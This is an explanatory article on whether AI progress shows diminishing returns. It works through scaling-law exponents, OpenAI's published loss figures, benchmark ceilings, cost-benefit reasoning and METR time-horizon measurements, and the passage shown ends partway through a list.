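# Diminishing returns in AI progress and how to evaluate incremental capability gains

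## What diminishing returns mean, and the terms needed to test them

Economists say that production has diminishing returns when each extra unit of an input adds less output than the unit before it. In artificial intelligence, the input is usually computing power, or the money that buys it, and the output is some measure of what the resulting system can do. Large language models are programs that learn from huge quantities of text to predict and produce more of it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have improved successive generations of these models partly by training them with far more computing power. Whether the next round of spending is worthwhile depends on how much it adds, and the same upgrade can look tiny on one measure and large on another.

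### Average and marginal returns

A table from an economics text at the University of Puget Sound gives a simple example of diminishing returns. A firm has a fixed amount of equipment and hires workers one at a time. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

| Workers | Total output | Marginal return (added by the last worker) | Average return (output per worker) |
|---|---|---|---|
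| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 18 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 24 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 26 | 2 | 6.5 |

Total output rises with each worker in the table, while the marginal return falls from 10 to 2. The average falls more slowly because it includes the more productive early workers. Someone deciding whether to hire a fourth worker needs the marginal figure. If a worker costs the equivalent of 4 units of output, the fourth loses the firm 2 units, even though the average for four workers is 6.5. The third worker adds 6 and is worth hiring, despite adding less than the second did. A textbook from Macmillan gives the general rule that diminishing returns are no reason to stop producing as long as the extra output is worth more than it costs.

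Averages can understate how quickly returns diminish. In CORE Econ's *Unit 1 Prosperity, inequality, and planetary limits*, 800 farmers grow 504,000 kilograms of grain, or 630 each, and 1,600 farmers on the same land grow 778,000, or 486 each. The average falls by less than a quarter, but the second 800 farmers add only 274,000 kilograms, or about 343 each, which is little more than half of what the first 800 produced.

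The words "on the same land" matter because the law of diminishing returns, as Open Textbooks for Hong Kong states it, concerns extra units of one input added to a fixed amount of another. In AI very little stays fixed, since chips, training methods and data all change between one model and the next. Simply comparing two models therefore mixes the return to computing power with the return to everything else.

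Some cases show diminishing returns more clearly. *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (2026) reports on a system that could retry an image task after failing. About 62% of tasks succeeded at the first attempt, 70% by the second, 75% by the third and 79% by the fifth. Each retry used more computing power, but the gain per retry shrank from eight percentage points to about two. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, gives a similar projection for an earlier generation of code-writing models. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the share of working programs from about 65% to about 75%. A billion dollars would raise it to about 80%, and a trillion only to 90%. CSET adds that the best recorded performance had already exceeded those figures because users had found cleverer ways to apply existing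 models.

People in AI also use the phrase more loosely. According to *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, a short note on the writer Gwern's website, they really mean that a model has done worse than the known scaling laws predict. (A scaling law is a fitted curve relating a model's performance to the computing power, data and size that went into it.) A model can perform exactly as the curve predicts even when returns along that curve diminish steeply, so returns can diminish in the strict sense but not in the looser one.

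### From spending to value

Several steps connect spending on AI to its economic benefit, and returns can fall at one step and rise at the next. Spending buys compute, the arithmetic operations that train a model. Compute lowers the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Lower loss tends to raise test scores, higher scores should mean that the model can do more work, and that work has some economic value.

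At the first link, prices and engineering determine how much compute a dollar buys. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, points out that scaling laws count operations regardless of the hardware that performs them. The cost of those operations depends on efficiency, so better chips and software can make the next increase in compute affordable even where the scaling curve is flattening.

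Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model assigned to the word that actually came next in a sentence, averaged over many words (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). A model that gave the right word a probability of 50% scores 0.69 on that word, and one that gave it 80% scores 0.22. Perplexity is the exponential of loss. More compute reliably lowers loss, but halving it took about a million times more compute on the curves OpenAI published in 2020, according to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025).

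Models with nearly equal loss can get very different test scores. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had nearly equal losses but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Lorica attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not reflect that stage at all; it describes the raw model produced by the first stage, pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training and the shift to models that reason step by step.

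Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much of models' improvement is not reflected in their loss. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, rose at a fixed perplexity about 52% as fast as the best such models improved overall. The uncertainty range is 35% to 75%, and Ivanov is not sure that the figure applies to the leading labs' closed models.

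At the next link, from test scores to work done, there is a good argument that returns can rise. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the fact that useful jobs have many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the job, it finishes a job of *t* steps with probability *p* to the power *t*. The longest job it can finish half the time therefore has a length of about

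H = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

As *p* approaches 1, the bottom of that fraction approaches zero and H shoots up. Turned round, the formula gives the accuracy a model needs if the length of its jobs is to keep doubling:

| Job length at even odds (steps) | Accuracy needed per step | Improvement on the row above (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | – |
| 2 | 70.7% | 20.7 |
| 4 | 84.1% | 13.4 |
| 8 | 91.7% | 7.6 |
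| 16 | 95.8% | 4.1 |
| 32 | 97.9% | 2.1 |

The job lengths show steady exponential growth, but someone who looked only at the accuracy column would conclude that progress was petering out.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant through a job and that the model never corrects itself, but Sinha and colleagues found that the first assumption does not hold for real models. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers, named a word each turn, and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best of that group fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns, partly because seeing their own earlier mistakes made models more likely to make new ones. Larger models lasted longer, and models that reasoned before answering were not affected by their past errors. The reasoning version of GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in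 one go, against 432 for the runner-up, Claude 4 Sonnet. Models can therefore handle longer jobs as they improve, but their accuracy on single steps is a poor guide to when those gains will come.

The last link, from work to value, has the weakest evidence. Sinha and colleagues say only that if value depends on the length of the jobs a model can do, short tests understate that value. CSET acknowledges that a small improvement may "unlock" a valuable or dangerous ability. A possible example comes from one experienced user's impression. In January 2026, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that it felt as though GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, were only incrementally better and yet had crossed "an invisible capability line" that opened up much harder coding problems (Willison, 2026).

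The effect of an extra dollar on final value is the product of the marginal returns at all the links. A very large marginal return at one link can offset a very small one at another, so a flattening loss curve cannot by itself show that AI spending has stopped adding value.

### Diminishing returns and slowing progress

Diminishing returns describe output against input. Slowing progress describes output against time. The two are easy to confuse, because both produce a curve that bends over, but one can occur without the other. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a model's score, and that developers increase compute tenfold every year:

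| Year | Compute | Score | Points gained in the year | Points per extra unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 10 | 110 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 100 | 120 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 130 | 10 | 0.011 |

The return on each unit of compute falls sharply, but progress does not slow. If compute instead doubles every year, the score rises by only 3 points a year. Progress slows in this case because compute grows more slowly, while the relation between compute and score stays the same.

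The invented growth rate in the table is close to the historical one. Forethought cites estimates that training compute was growing fourfold a year, and that better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of three each year. Together, these raise "effective" compute twelvefold a year, or tenfold about every eleven months. Forethought concludes that AI progress has been impressive relative to the time it took, but unimpressive relative to the resources it used. According to Lu, sustaining fast progress despite this takes repeated gains in efficiency, without which each further step would require too many resources.

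Many charts of AI progress have dates on the horizontal axis, so they show only its pace. The research group Epoch AI recorded a rise in the top score on its capabilities index from 144.6 in March 2025 to 158.6 a year later. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Cotra and Denain (2026) used these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to calculate that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. This acceleration is compatible with rising, falling or flat returns to compute. Raschka, looking at the same data, wished for a version with training compute on the horizontal axis, which a test of returns would need.

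### Altman's two-part claim

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known argument that AI has diminishing returns but still deserves more money. In *Three Observations* (February 2025), he wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". He also wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and that the value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature". He therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

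If intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources, it has diminishing returns. When every tenfold increase in resources adds one unit of intelligence, each unit costs ten times as much as the one before. For the return on spending to stay constant, each unit must also multiply the system's value by ten. If it multiplies value by five, the return on spending diminishes; if by twenty, it increases. Faster-than-linear growth in value is therefore not enough, and exponential growth is enough only if value rises at least tenfold with each unit. With super-exponential growth, the multiplier itself keeps rising and would eventually exceed ten, however low it began.

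The argument therefore depends on the claim about value, for which Altman offers no figures. He supports the claim about falling prices with an example, that the price per token (roughly a word) dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. For the logarithm, he cites the scaling laws. He also runs a company that needs the investment, but neither that nor the missing figures makes him wrong. Forethought, which is far less impressed by the scaling laws, agrees that financial returns might grow much faster than technical quality, and that returns to resources might then increase.

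### One lab, two projects

A lab with a successful model and $100 million to spend could put the money into another tuned release of that model or into an open-ended project on a new way for machines to learn.

The tuned release is an incremental capability gain, meaning an improvement to an existing kind of system by known methods, such as more compute, more data or further training. The lab can forecast the result fairly well. Incremental gains can also be large. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, finds that techniques applied after a model's initial training are a growing source of improvements, including some of the largest recent advances in mathematics and programming.

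The learning project is fundamental research, which seeks new knowledge or methods whose uses nobody yet knows and whose results many others can build on. It may produce nothing, but if it succeeds, it could change the returns themselves. Forethought observes that people learn from far less text than the internet contains, so more efficient methods must be possible, and that someone who found one could apply it with all the computing power the industry has already built. Real projects often mix the two kinds of work, and people disagree about where the boundary lies.

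Deployment means putting a model to use, and either project could lead to it. Bengio and colleagues count both use inside the developer's company and release to customers. If the lab's engineers start writing code with the tuned model in March and customers get it in June, deployment began in March.

### Weighing costs and benefits

Cost-benefit analysis is the standard way to compare such choices. The analyst compares the world with the change to the world without it, rather than the world before and after. If a rival would have released an equally good model a month later, the lab's release adds only the benefit of having such a model a month earlier. The analyst then counts the gains and losses of everyone affected, puts them in money where possible, discounts those that come later, since a dollar in ten years is worth less than a dollar now, and states how uncertain the figures are. Say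 the tuned release would return $150 million in a year, while the learning project has one chance in ten of returning $3 billion in ten years. At a discount rate of 5%, the release is worth $43 million more than it costs and the project, on average, $84 million more. At 12%, the release is still ahead by $34 million, but the project loses $3 million on average. The ranking therefore depends on the discount rate, and these averages do not show that the project has a nine in ten chance of failing.

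Those sums cover only the lab, so they leave out externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who are not party to the decision. If the lab publishes its new method and other companies use it without paying, they receive a benefit that economists call a knowledge spillover. If criminals use the tuned model for fraud, the victims bear a cost. A social test has to include these effects, which a private test leaves out.

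Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose the first $10 million of the learning project would show whether the method works. The lab could then spend the other $90 million only in the one case in ten where the method works, and its expected cost would fall from $100 million to $19 million. The option to stop is worth $81 million, nearly as much as the whole project seemed to be worth at the 5% rate. But waiting can be risky. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

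## How much improvement additional computing power buys

Of all the links between spending on AI and its value, the one from compute to loss has the best measurements. Researchers train a series of models with different amounts of compute, record each model's loss and fit a curve through the results. A power law usually fits well:

L = L₀ + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. L₀ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict with certainty how a sentence will continue. A is a constant that depends on the methods and data. The exponent α (alpha) determines how fast the loss above L₀ shrinks as compute grows.

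### What a small exponent means

Multiplying compute by k multiplies the loss above the floor by k^(−α). If α is 0.05, doubling compute cuts that loss by 3.4%, since 2^(−0.05) is about 0.966. Halving the loss above the floor takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute. With an α of 0.05, that is 2^20, or about a million times as much.

| Exponent α | Cut from doubling compute | Cut from ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve the loss above the floor |
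|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.4% | 10.9% | 1,048,576 times |
| 0.1 | 6.7% | 20.6% | 1,024 times |
| 0.155 | 10.2% | 30.0% | 88 times |

Each doubling of compute removes the same percentage of the remaining reducible loss, so the absolute improvement keeps shrinking. The return on a single extra operation, given by the slope of the curve, α × A × C^(−α−1), falls even faster. When α is 0.05, a tenfold increase in compute reduces this return by 91%.

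The top and bottom rows roughly match the two best-known scaling laws. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published the earlier one in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Kaplan went on to co-found Anthropic, and still calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues worked out how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, give 0.057 as the compute exponent in the 2020 law. For the 2022 law they use L = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155), which implies the following losses:

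| Training compute (operations) | Loss above the floor | Total loss | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 0.595 | 2.295 | – |
| 10^22 | 0.416 | 2.116 | 0.179 |
| 10^23 | 0.291 | 1.991 | 0.125 |
| 10^24 | 0.204 | 1.904 | 0.087 |
| 10^25 | 0.143 | 1.843 | 0.061 |
| 10^26 | 0.100 | 1.800 | 0.043 |

Going from 10^24 to 10^25 operations removes 30% of the loss above the floor but only about 3% of the total. This difference is central to the case against further scaling in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (Succi, Coveney and Hansen, 2026). Succi and colleagues put the exponents of large language models mostly between 0.05 and 0.10. Critics had objected that such figures are low because the fits leave out the floor. Succi and colleagues reply that including the floor raises the exponent only for the loss above it, and that the total still flattens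 well below the size of today's largest models. If the floor is 1% of the initial loss and the exponent above it is one third, the floor starts to dominate at about a million units of data. They call this regime unsustainable because, with an exponent of 0.1, halving the loss takes 1,024 times the resources.

The arithmetic is right, but halving the loss is a strange target. No amount of compute could halve a total loss of 1.9 when the floor is 1.7. Models have become far more capable with much smaller reductions. On OpenAI's test data, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76, only a sixth lower, started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

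Succi and colleagues also use an argument from earlier work by Sharma and Kaplan to explain why exponents might be small. The argument assumes that the data vary in d independent ways and that a model learns by dividing this d-dimensional space into small cells. Halving the width of the cells takes 2^d times as many of them. If the model fits a straight line within each cell, its squared error falls to a sixteenth, so error falls as the number of cells to the power −4/d. Succi and colleagues put d at roughly 100 for modern chatbots, which would give an exponent of 0.04, and jagged data would make it smaller still. They infer that any dataset with d above 40 must have an exponent below 0.1. But they also describe 4/d as a lower bound on the exponent, which would not rule out a larger one.

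### Why small developers might catch up

Gundlach and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same kind of curve. If extra compute buys the richest lab less and less, they argue, models trained on small budgets should eventually perform almost as well as the best. The argument has three steps:

1. Two developers start with $1,000 each, enough for about 10^20 operations. The small developer spends the same amount on every new model, while the large one multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year.
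2. Both benefit from better hardware, which gives 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, which are worth another factor of 2.8. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the large one's 14-fold.
3. Both follow the same scaling law towards the same floor. The gap between them opens while the large developer pulls ahead, then closes as it runs out of loss to remove.

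Putting these growth rates into the 2022 law gives the following figures:

| Year | Large developer's spending | Loss above the floor, small developer | Loss above the floor, large developer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |

The large developer's lead over the small one peaks after a little over three years. By year 10, the large developer is spending about 336,000 times as much as the small one, but its lead is less than half what it was in year 3. With the lower exponent of the 2020 law, the lead peaks after about ten years.

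Diminishing returns limit how far the large developer can get ahead, but the small developer can catch up only because progress in hardware and algorithms is available to both. Without that progress, the small developer would stay 0.85 above the floor, and the gap between the two would widen towards 0.85. A lab that kept its best algorithms secret could therefore preserve part of its lead.

Two models with a small gap in loss can also be easy to tell apart. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer, who sees the probabilities both models assign, would need to identify the better predictor with a 5% chance of error. The number of tokens needed is about 2.65 divided by the gap. This is 13 tokens when the gap peaks and 30 in year 10. Even a gap of 0.01 would take only 265 tokens, the length of a long paragraph.

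The argument assumes that the goal is to predict a fixed body of human text. Only a limited number of abilities help with this, and as models grow, the ones they have left to learn are increasingly rare. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether the result holds for models trained by reinforcement learning or on AI-generated data, since these models can acquire skills that human text does not contain. Two developers would then no longer be approaching the same floor. The argument can also fail on ordinary text, because models with similar average loss can differ in ability. For example, only a tiny share of text involves arithmetic, so a model that has learned to add may have almost the same average loss as one that has not. In a contest, such as a game or a cyberattack, a slight edge may decide who wins, and the stronger side can look for situations that its opponent handles badly.

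The evidence from real models up to 2025 is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, the best model's lead over cheap ones shrank quickly. But that comparison uses the cost of running models, and the argument is about training budgets. When Gundlach and colleagues used model size as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap appeared to stay constant or even grow. They had expected the gap not to peak until around 2027 for the small models in question, so these data neither confirm nor refute the argument.

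### When the test has a ceiling

Claims that AI progress has hit a "wall" often rest on test scores, which have a maximum. Shukla (2025) estimates in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* that each tenfold increase in compute now adds only 1 to 2 percentage points on MMLU-Pro. That figure is a rough average of gains that fall steeply, since Shukla puts the gain per tenfold increase at about 12 points for models trained with 10^25 operations, 3 points at 10^26 and less than 1 beyond 10^27.

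A score that cannot exceed 100% has to flatten as it approaches 100%. Shukla fitted an S-shaped curve that levels off near 95% and anchored it to just two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1. On such a curve, a model that scores 90% can gain at most about 5 points, however much compute its developer adds. The choice of curve therefore produces much of the plateau. Shukla also uses 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but in Hoffmann's law that is the exponent for model size alone. Additional compute has to be split between a larger model and more training text, so the exponent for compute is only about half as large.

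A simple example shows how much the choice of test matters. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute raises a model's underlying ability by the same amount, and that the same three models take an easy test and a hard one, each with an S-shaped relation between ability and score:

| Compute | Score on the easy test | Gain (points) | Score on the hard test | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
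| 1 | 88% | – | 5% | – |
| 10 | 95% | 7 | 12% | 7 |
| 100 | 98% | 3 | 27% | 15 |

The return on each tenfold increase in computing power would appear to have more than halved if measured only on the easy test, but to have doubled if measured only on the hard one. Even on the easy test, the share of wrong answers falls by more than half at each step, from 12% to 5% to 2%. Gundlach and colleagues' conversion of loss into scores on MMLU, an older version of the exam, has a similar weakness. It caps scores at 80% because no model in their data had scored higher.

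### Better methods and new inputs

Developers can also improve models without using more compute, because better data and algorithms lower the loss that a given amount of compute achieves. Gundlach and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress has the same effect as multiplying compute by 2.8 each year. At an exponent of 0.155, that would remove about 15% of the loss above the floor every year. Such progress usually shifts the curve without changing its exponent, so the next tenfold increase in compute still removes 30% of the remaining loss above the floor. Raising the exponent would help much more. An increase from 0.05 to 0.1 would reduce the compute needed to halve the loss above the floor from about a million times the current amount to about a thousand times.

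Compute used for reinforcement learning has its own returns, and nobody has established a standard curve for them. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Some studies found that success rates improved less and less as compute increased, others that loss kept falling as a power law, and others that the quality of the training problems mattered more than their quantity. The gains can still be large, as the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 suggests.

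Reasoning at the time of use is another input, since every token a reasoning model writes before it answers takes compute. A developer can train a model once for all later queries, but each query needs its own reasoning. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), progress on three of four measures sped up when reasoning models arrived. Developers increased both reinforcement learning and reasoning at the time of use over the same few months, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

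Laber and colleagues measured how a reasoning model's size affects what it can solve. They tested five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The models had to add up lists of numbers, check whether brackets matched, tell whether a string had an odd or even number of ones, and find the item at a given position in a list. The problems ranged from 2 to 500 items long, with 100 problems at each length.

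A model's chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially with problem length, as expected if it has a constant chance of making an error at each step. On addition, the length over which accuracy decayed rose from about 26 numbers for the smallest model to about 364 for the largest. Across the model family, this length grew as model size to the power 0.69 (uncertainty range 0.53 to 0.85), so doubling a model's size let it handle lists about 1.6 times as long.

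An exponent below 1 means diminishing returns, but they are mild compared with those for loss. A model needs to be about 2.7 times as large to handle lists twice as long. Larger models normally need more training text too, so under the usual rule that compute rises with the square of model size, training would take about 7.5 times the compute. That is far less than a thousand or a million times, although adding numbers is much simpler than most work. The five models also learned from the output of a stronger one, so their results may not carry over to models trained from scratch.

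Larger models used about as many tokens as small ones to reach a correct answer, and each token takes more computing power to produce on a larger model. More reasoning does not always help, either. Laber and colleagues cite experiments in which accuracy on mathematics and logic problems peaked at some length of reasoning and then declined.

Gundlach and colleagues doubt that spending more compute on reasoning when a model is used avoids the diminishing returns seen with training compute. They rely on a model by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson in which performance depends on training compute multiplied by reasoning compute, so a developer can halve one and double the other with no change in performance. More reasoning then has the same effect as more training, and its returns diminish in the same way. They grant that reasoning might differ in kind, for instance if its output became a new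 source of training data.

### OpenAI's loss record

Kaplan notes that labs rarely publish their models' losses, so Pachocki's November 2026 post gave outsiders an unusual view of recent models. It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which was not in their training data. Pachocki considers this measurement the most important because he thinks later techniques mostly make use of intelligence that comes from learning to predict text.

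According to overfeed.news, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and more recent models have gone below 0.8. At these losses, GPT-3.5 typically assigned the correct next token a probability of 37%, and GPT-4 assigned it 40%. The probability is 47% at a loss of 0.76, where the breakthroughs in mathematics began. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, where the probability is about 50%.

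The sevenfold acceleration that Cotra and Denain calculated depends on how the trend is fitted. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR, the independent AI evaluator where they work, now gives a range of four to ten times. If effective compute had grown at a steady rate along an unchanging power law, loss would have fallen by a smaller amount each year. The acceleration therefore rules out the simplest form of diminishing returns, in which labs keep buying compute at the same pace and get smaller and smaller improvements from it.

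It does not show that compute itself now buys more. To see why, take the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 and ask how much additional compute it would have needed with no change in methods. OpenAI has released neither the exponent nor the floor for this test, and the answer depends heavily on both:

| Exponent | Compute needed if the floor is 0 | Compute needed if the floor is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.155 | 3 times | 19 times |
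| 0.05 | 37 times | 9,000 times |

Methods did change, which makes the calculation even less certain. Measuring the return to compute alone would require models trained with the same methods and data but different amounts of compute.

The break may not reflect any change in returns. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI also had computing power that it had not yet used for pretraining. The sudden improvement might therefore be a one-time gain from using this accumulated research and computing power. The commenter does not claim that this is definitely what happened, only that any other explanation has to be more convincing.

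Anthropic's figures give this account some support. According to Techkoll, Kaplan published the company's loss curve in December 2026, and METR found that it also seems to fall faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept declining before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat, so Anthropic would have had less catching up to do. However, the two companies used different test data, so their curves are not directly comparable.

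Some also doubt the measurement. Mowshowitz worries that the chart may not correct for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. OpenAI admits that its sample of test data is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely. Ord has also objected that recent models train more heavily on code, which would inflate their results on a test made of code. Ivanov's results weaken this objection somewhat. Across 19 models with downloadable weights, losses on code, web text and other material correlated strongly, and the estimated trend was similar whichever material was used.

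Indices of capability don't show the sharp break seen in loss. Three METR researchers offered a possible reason in a note of 5 December 2026, which Techkoll summarises. Models also differ in how well they use the tokens they write while working on a problem, and getting better at this can raise test scores even when loss barely changes. If OpenAI's earlier gains came mostly from better use of tokens and its recent ones mostly from pretraining, capability could have risen steadily while loss first stalled and then fell sharply.

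## Whether AI capability is growing more slowly

A test score shows which of two models did better, but not how much more capable the better one is, so whether progress looks slower depends partly on how one converts scores into amounts of capability. Recent results on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, illustrate this. On the revised version of its hardest part, Tier 4, GPT-5.5 scored about 75% and Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September 2026 the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%.

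| Model | Score | Gain (points) | Odds of a right answer | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75% | – | 3 to 1 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 13 | 7.3 to 1 | 2.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 9.6 | 41 to 1 | 5.5 |

Astra's improvement on Fable 5 is smaller than Fable 5's improvement on GPT-5.5 when measured in percentage points, but more than twice as large when measured in odds. Neither measure suits every purpose. Someone with a list of unsolved problems may care about the share a model solves, while someone who has to catch its mistakes will care more that the share of wrong answers fell from 12% to 2.4%.

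The rise over the whole period was fast on any scale. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 was still below 10% in early 2026. The comparison is not exact because Epoch has revised the problems since the launch. Epoch now considers the tier saturated, meaning that the leading models score too high to be usefully compared on it.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, notes that models now take only months to saturate tests that were meant to stay hard for years. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI, the leading models gained 30 percentage points in a single year. Faulty questions can also lower the highest score a model can reach. One review cited in the report estimated that 2% of questions were invalid on one mathematics test and 42% on another. Because researchers keep replacing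 old tests with harder ones, no single test covers enough years to show a long trend.

### Putting many tests on one scale

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, offers a way round this. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a version of it to build the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that a model's score on a test follows

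score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability and D is the test's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope α, the test's discrimination, determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes D. If α is 1, a model one unit above D scores 73%, two units 88%, three units 95% and four units 98%. Each additional unit of capability adds fewer points, as on any test with a ceiling.

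Ho and colleagues fitted all the values of C, D and α together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Because many models took several of the same tests, the method can compare an old model with a new one even if they have no test in common.

The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65 in the original paper and has 150 on the current index, which Epoch anchors by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. A model at 165 is therefore not 10% more capable than GPT-5. The spacing between models also depends on the assumed S-curve. Another curve that fitted the scores about as well could stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. The order of the models is more reliable. *Messier* (2026) describes a separate collection of results and a simpler formula that gives every test the same discrimination. Its ranking of the 74 models it shares with Epoch's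 index had a correlation of 0.84 with Epoch's ranking. This supports Epoch's ordering but does not test the size of the gaps between models.

### Time horizons

METR measures AI capability in a unit that has meaning outside AI, the time a person needs to do a task. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. The researchers time skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then have each model try the same tasks. For each model, they fit a curve relating its chance of success to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which it has a 50% chance of success. The horizon does not depend on how long the model takes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 4 minutes. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR originally found that the time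 horizon of frontier models had doubled every seven months since 2019.

Exponential growth in time horizons and steady growth on Epoch's index can describe the same progress. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability predicts the logarithm of its time horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85). On their original scale, the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, and each rise of that size corresponded to a time horizon about 7.6 times as long. The same progress therefore appears as a straight line on a chart of the index and as a steepening curve on a chart of time horizons, so the shape of a curve alone is weak evidence of whether AI is advancing steadily or explosively.

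Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor also does not always add the same difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 METR tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the growth in horizons between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was in the 2-to-30-minute range, so it may have represented less progress than the same multiple would today. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons grew exponentially.

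The human completion times are also uncertain, but this affects the level of the horizons more than their growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a plausible systematic error could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. If every horizon is twice as long as METR thought, the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change it, as could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for that.

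METR's tasks have been saturating too. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. With few tasks left that the best models fail, their estimated horizons depend more on details of the analysis. A correction that METR (2026) described in March cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

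### Epoch's test for a change of pace

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four measures:

- its own capabilities index
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
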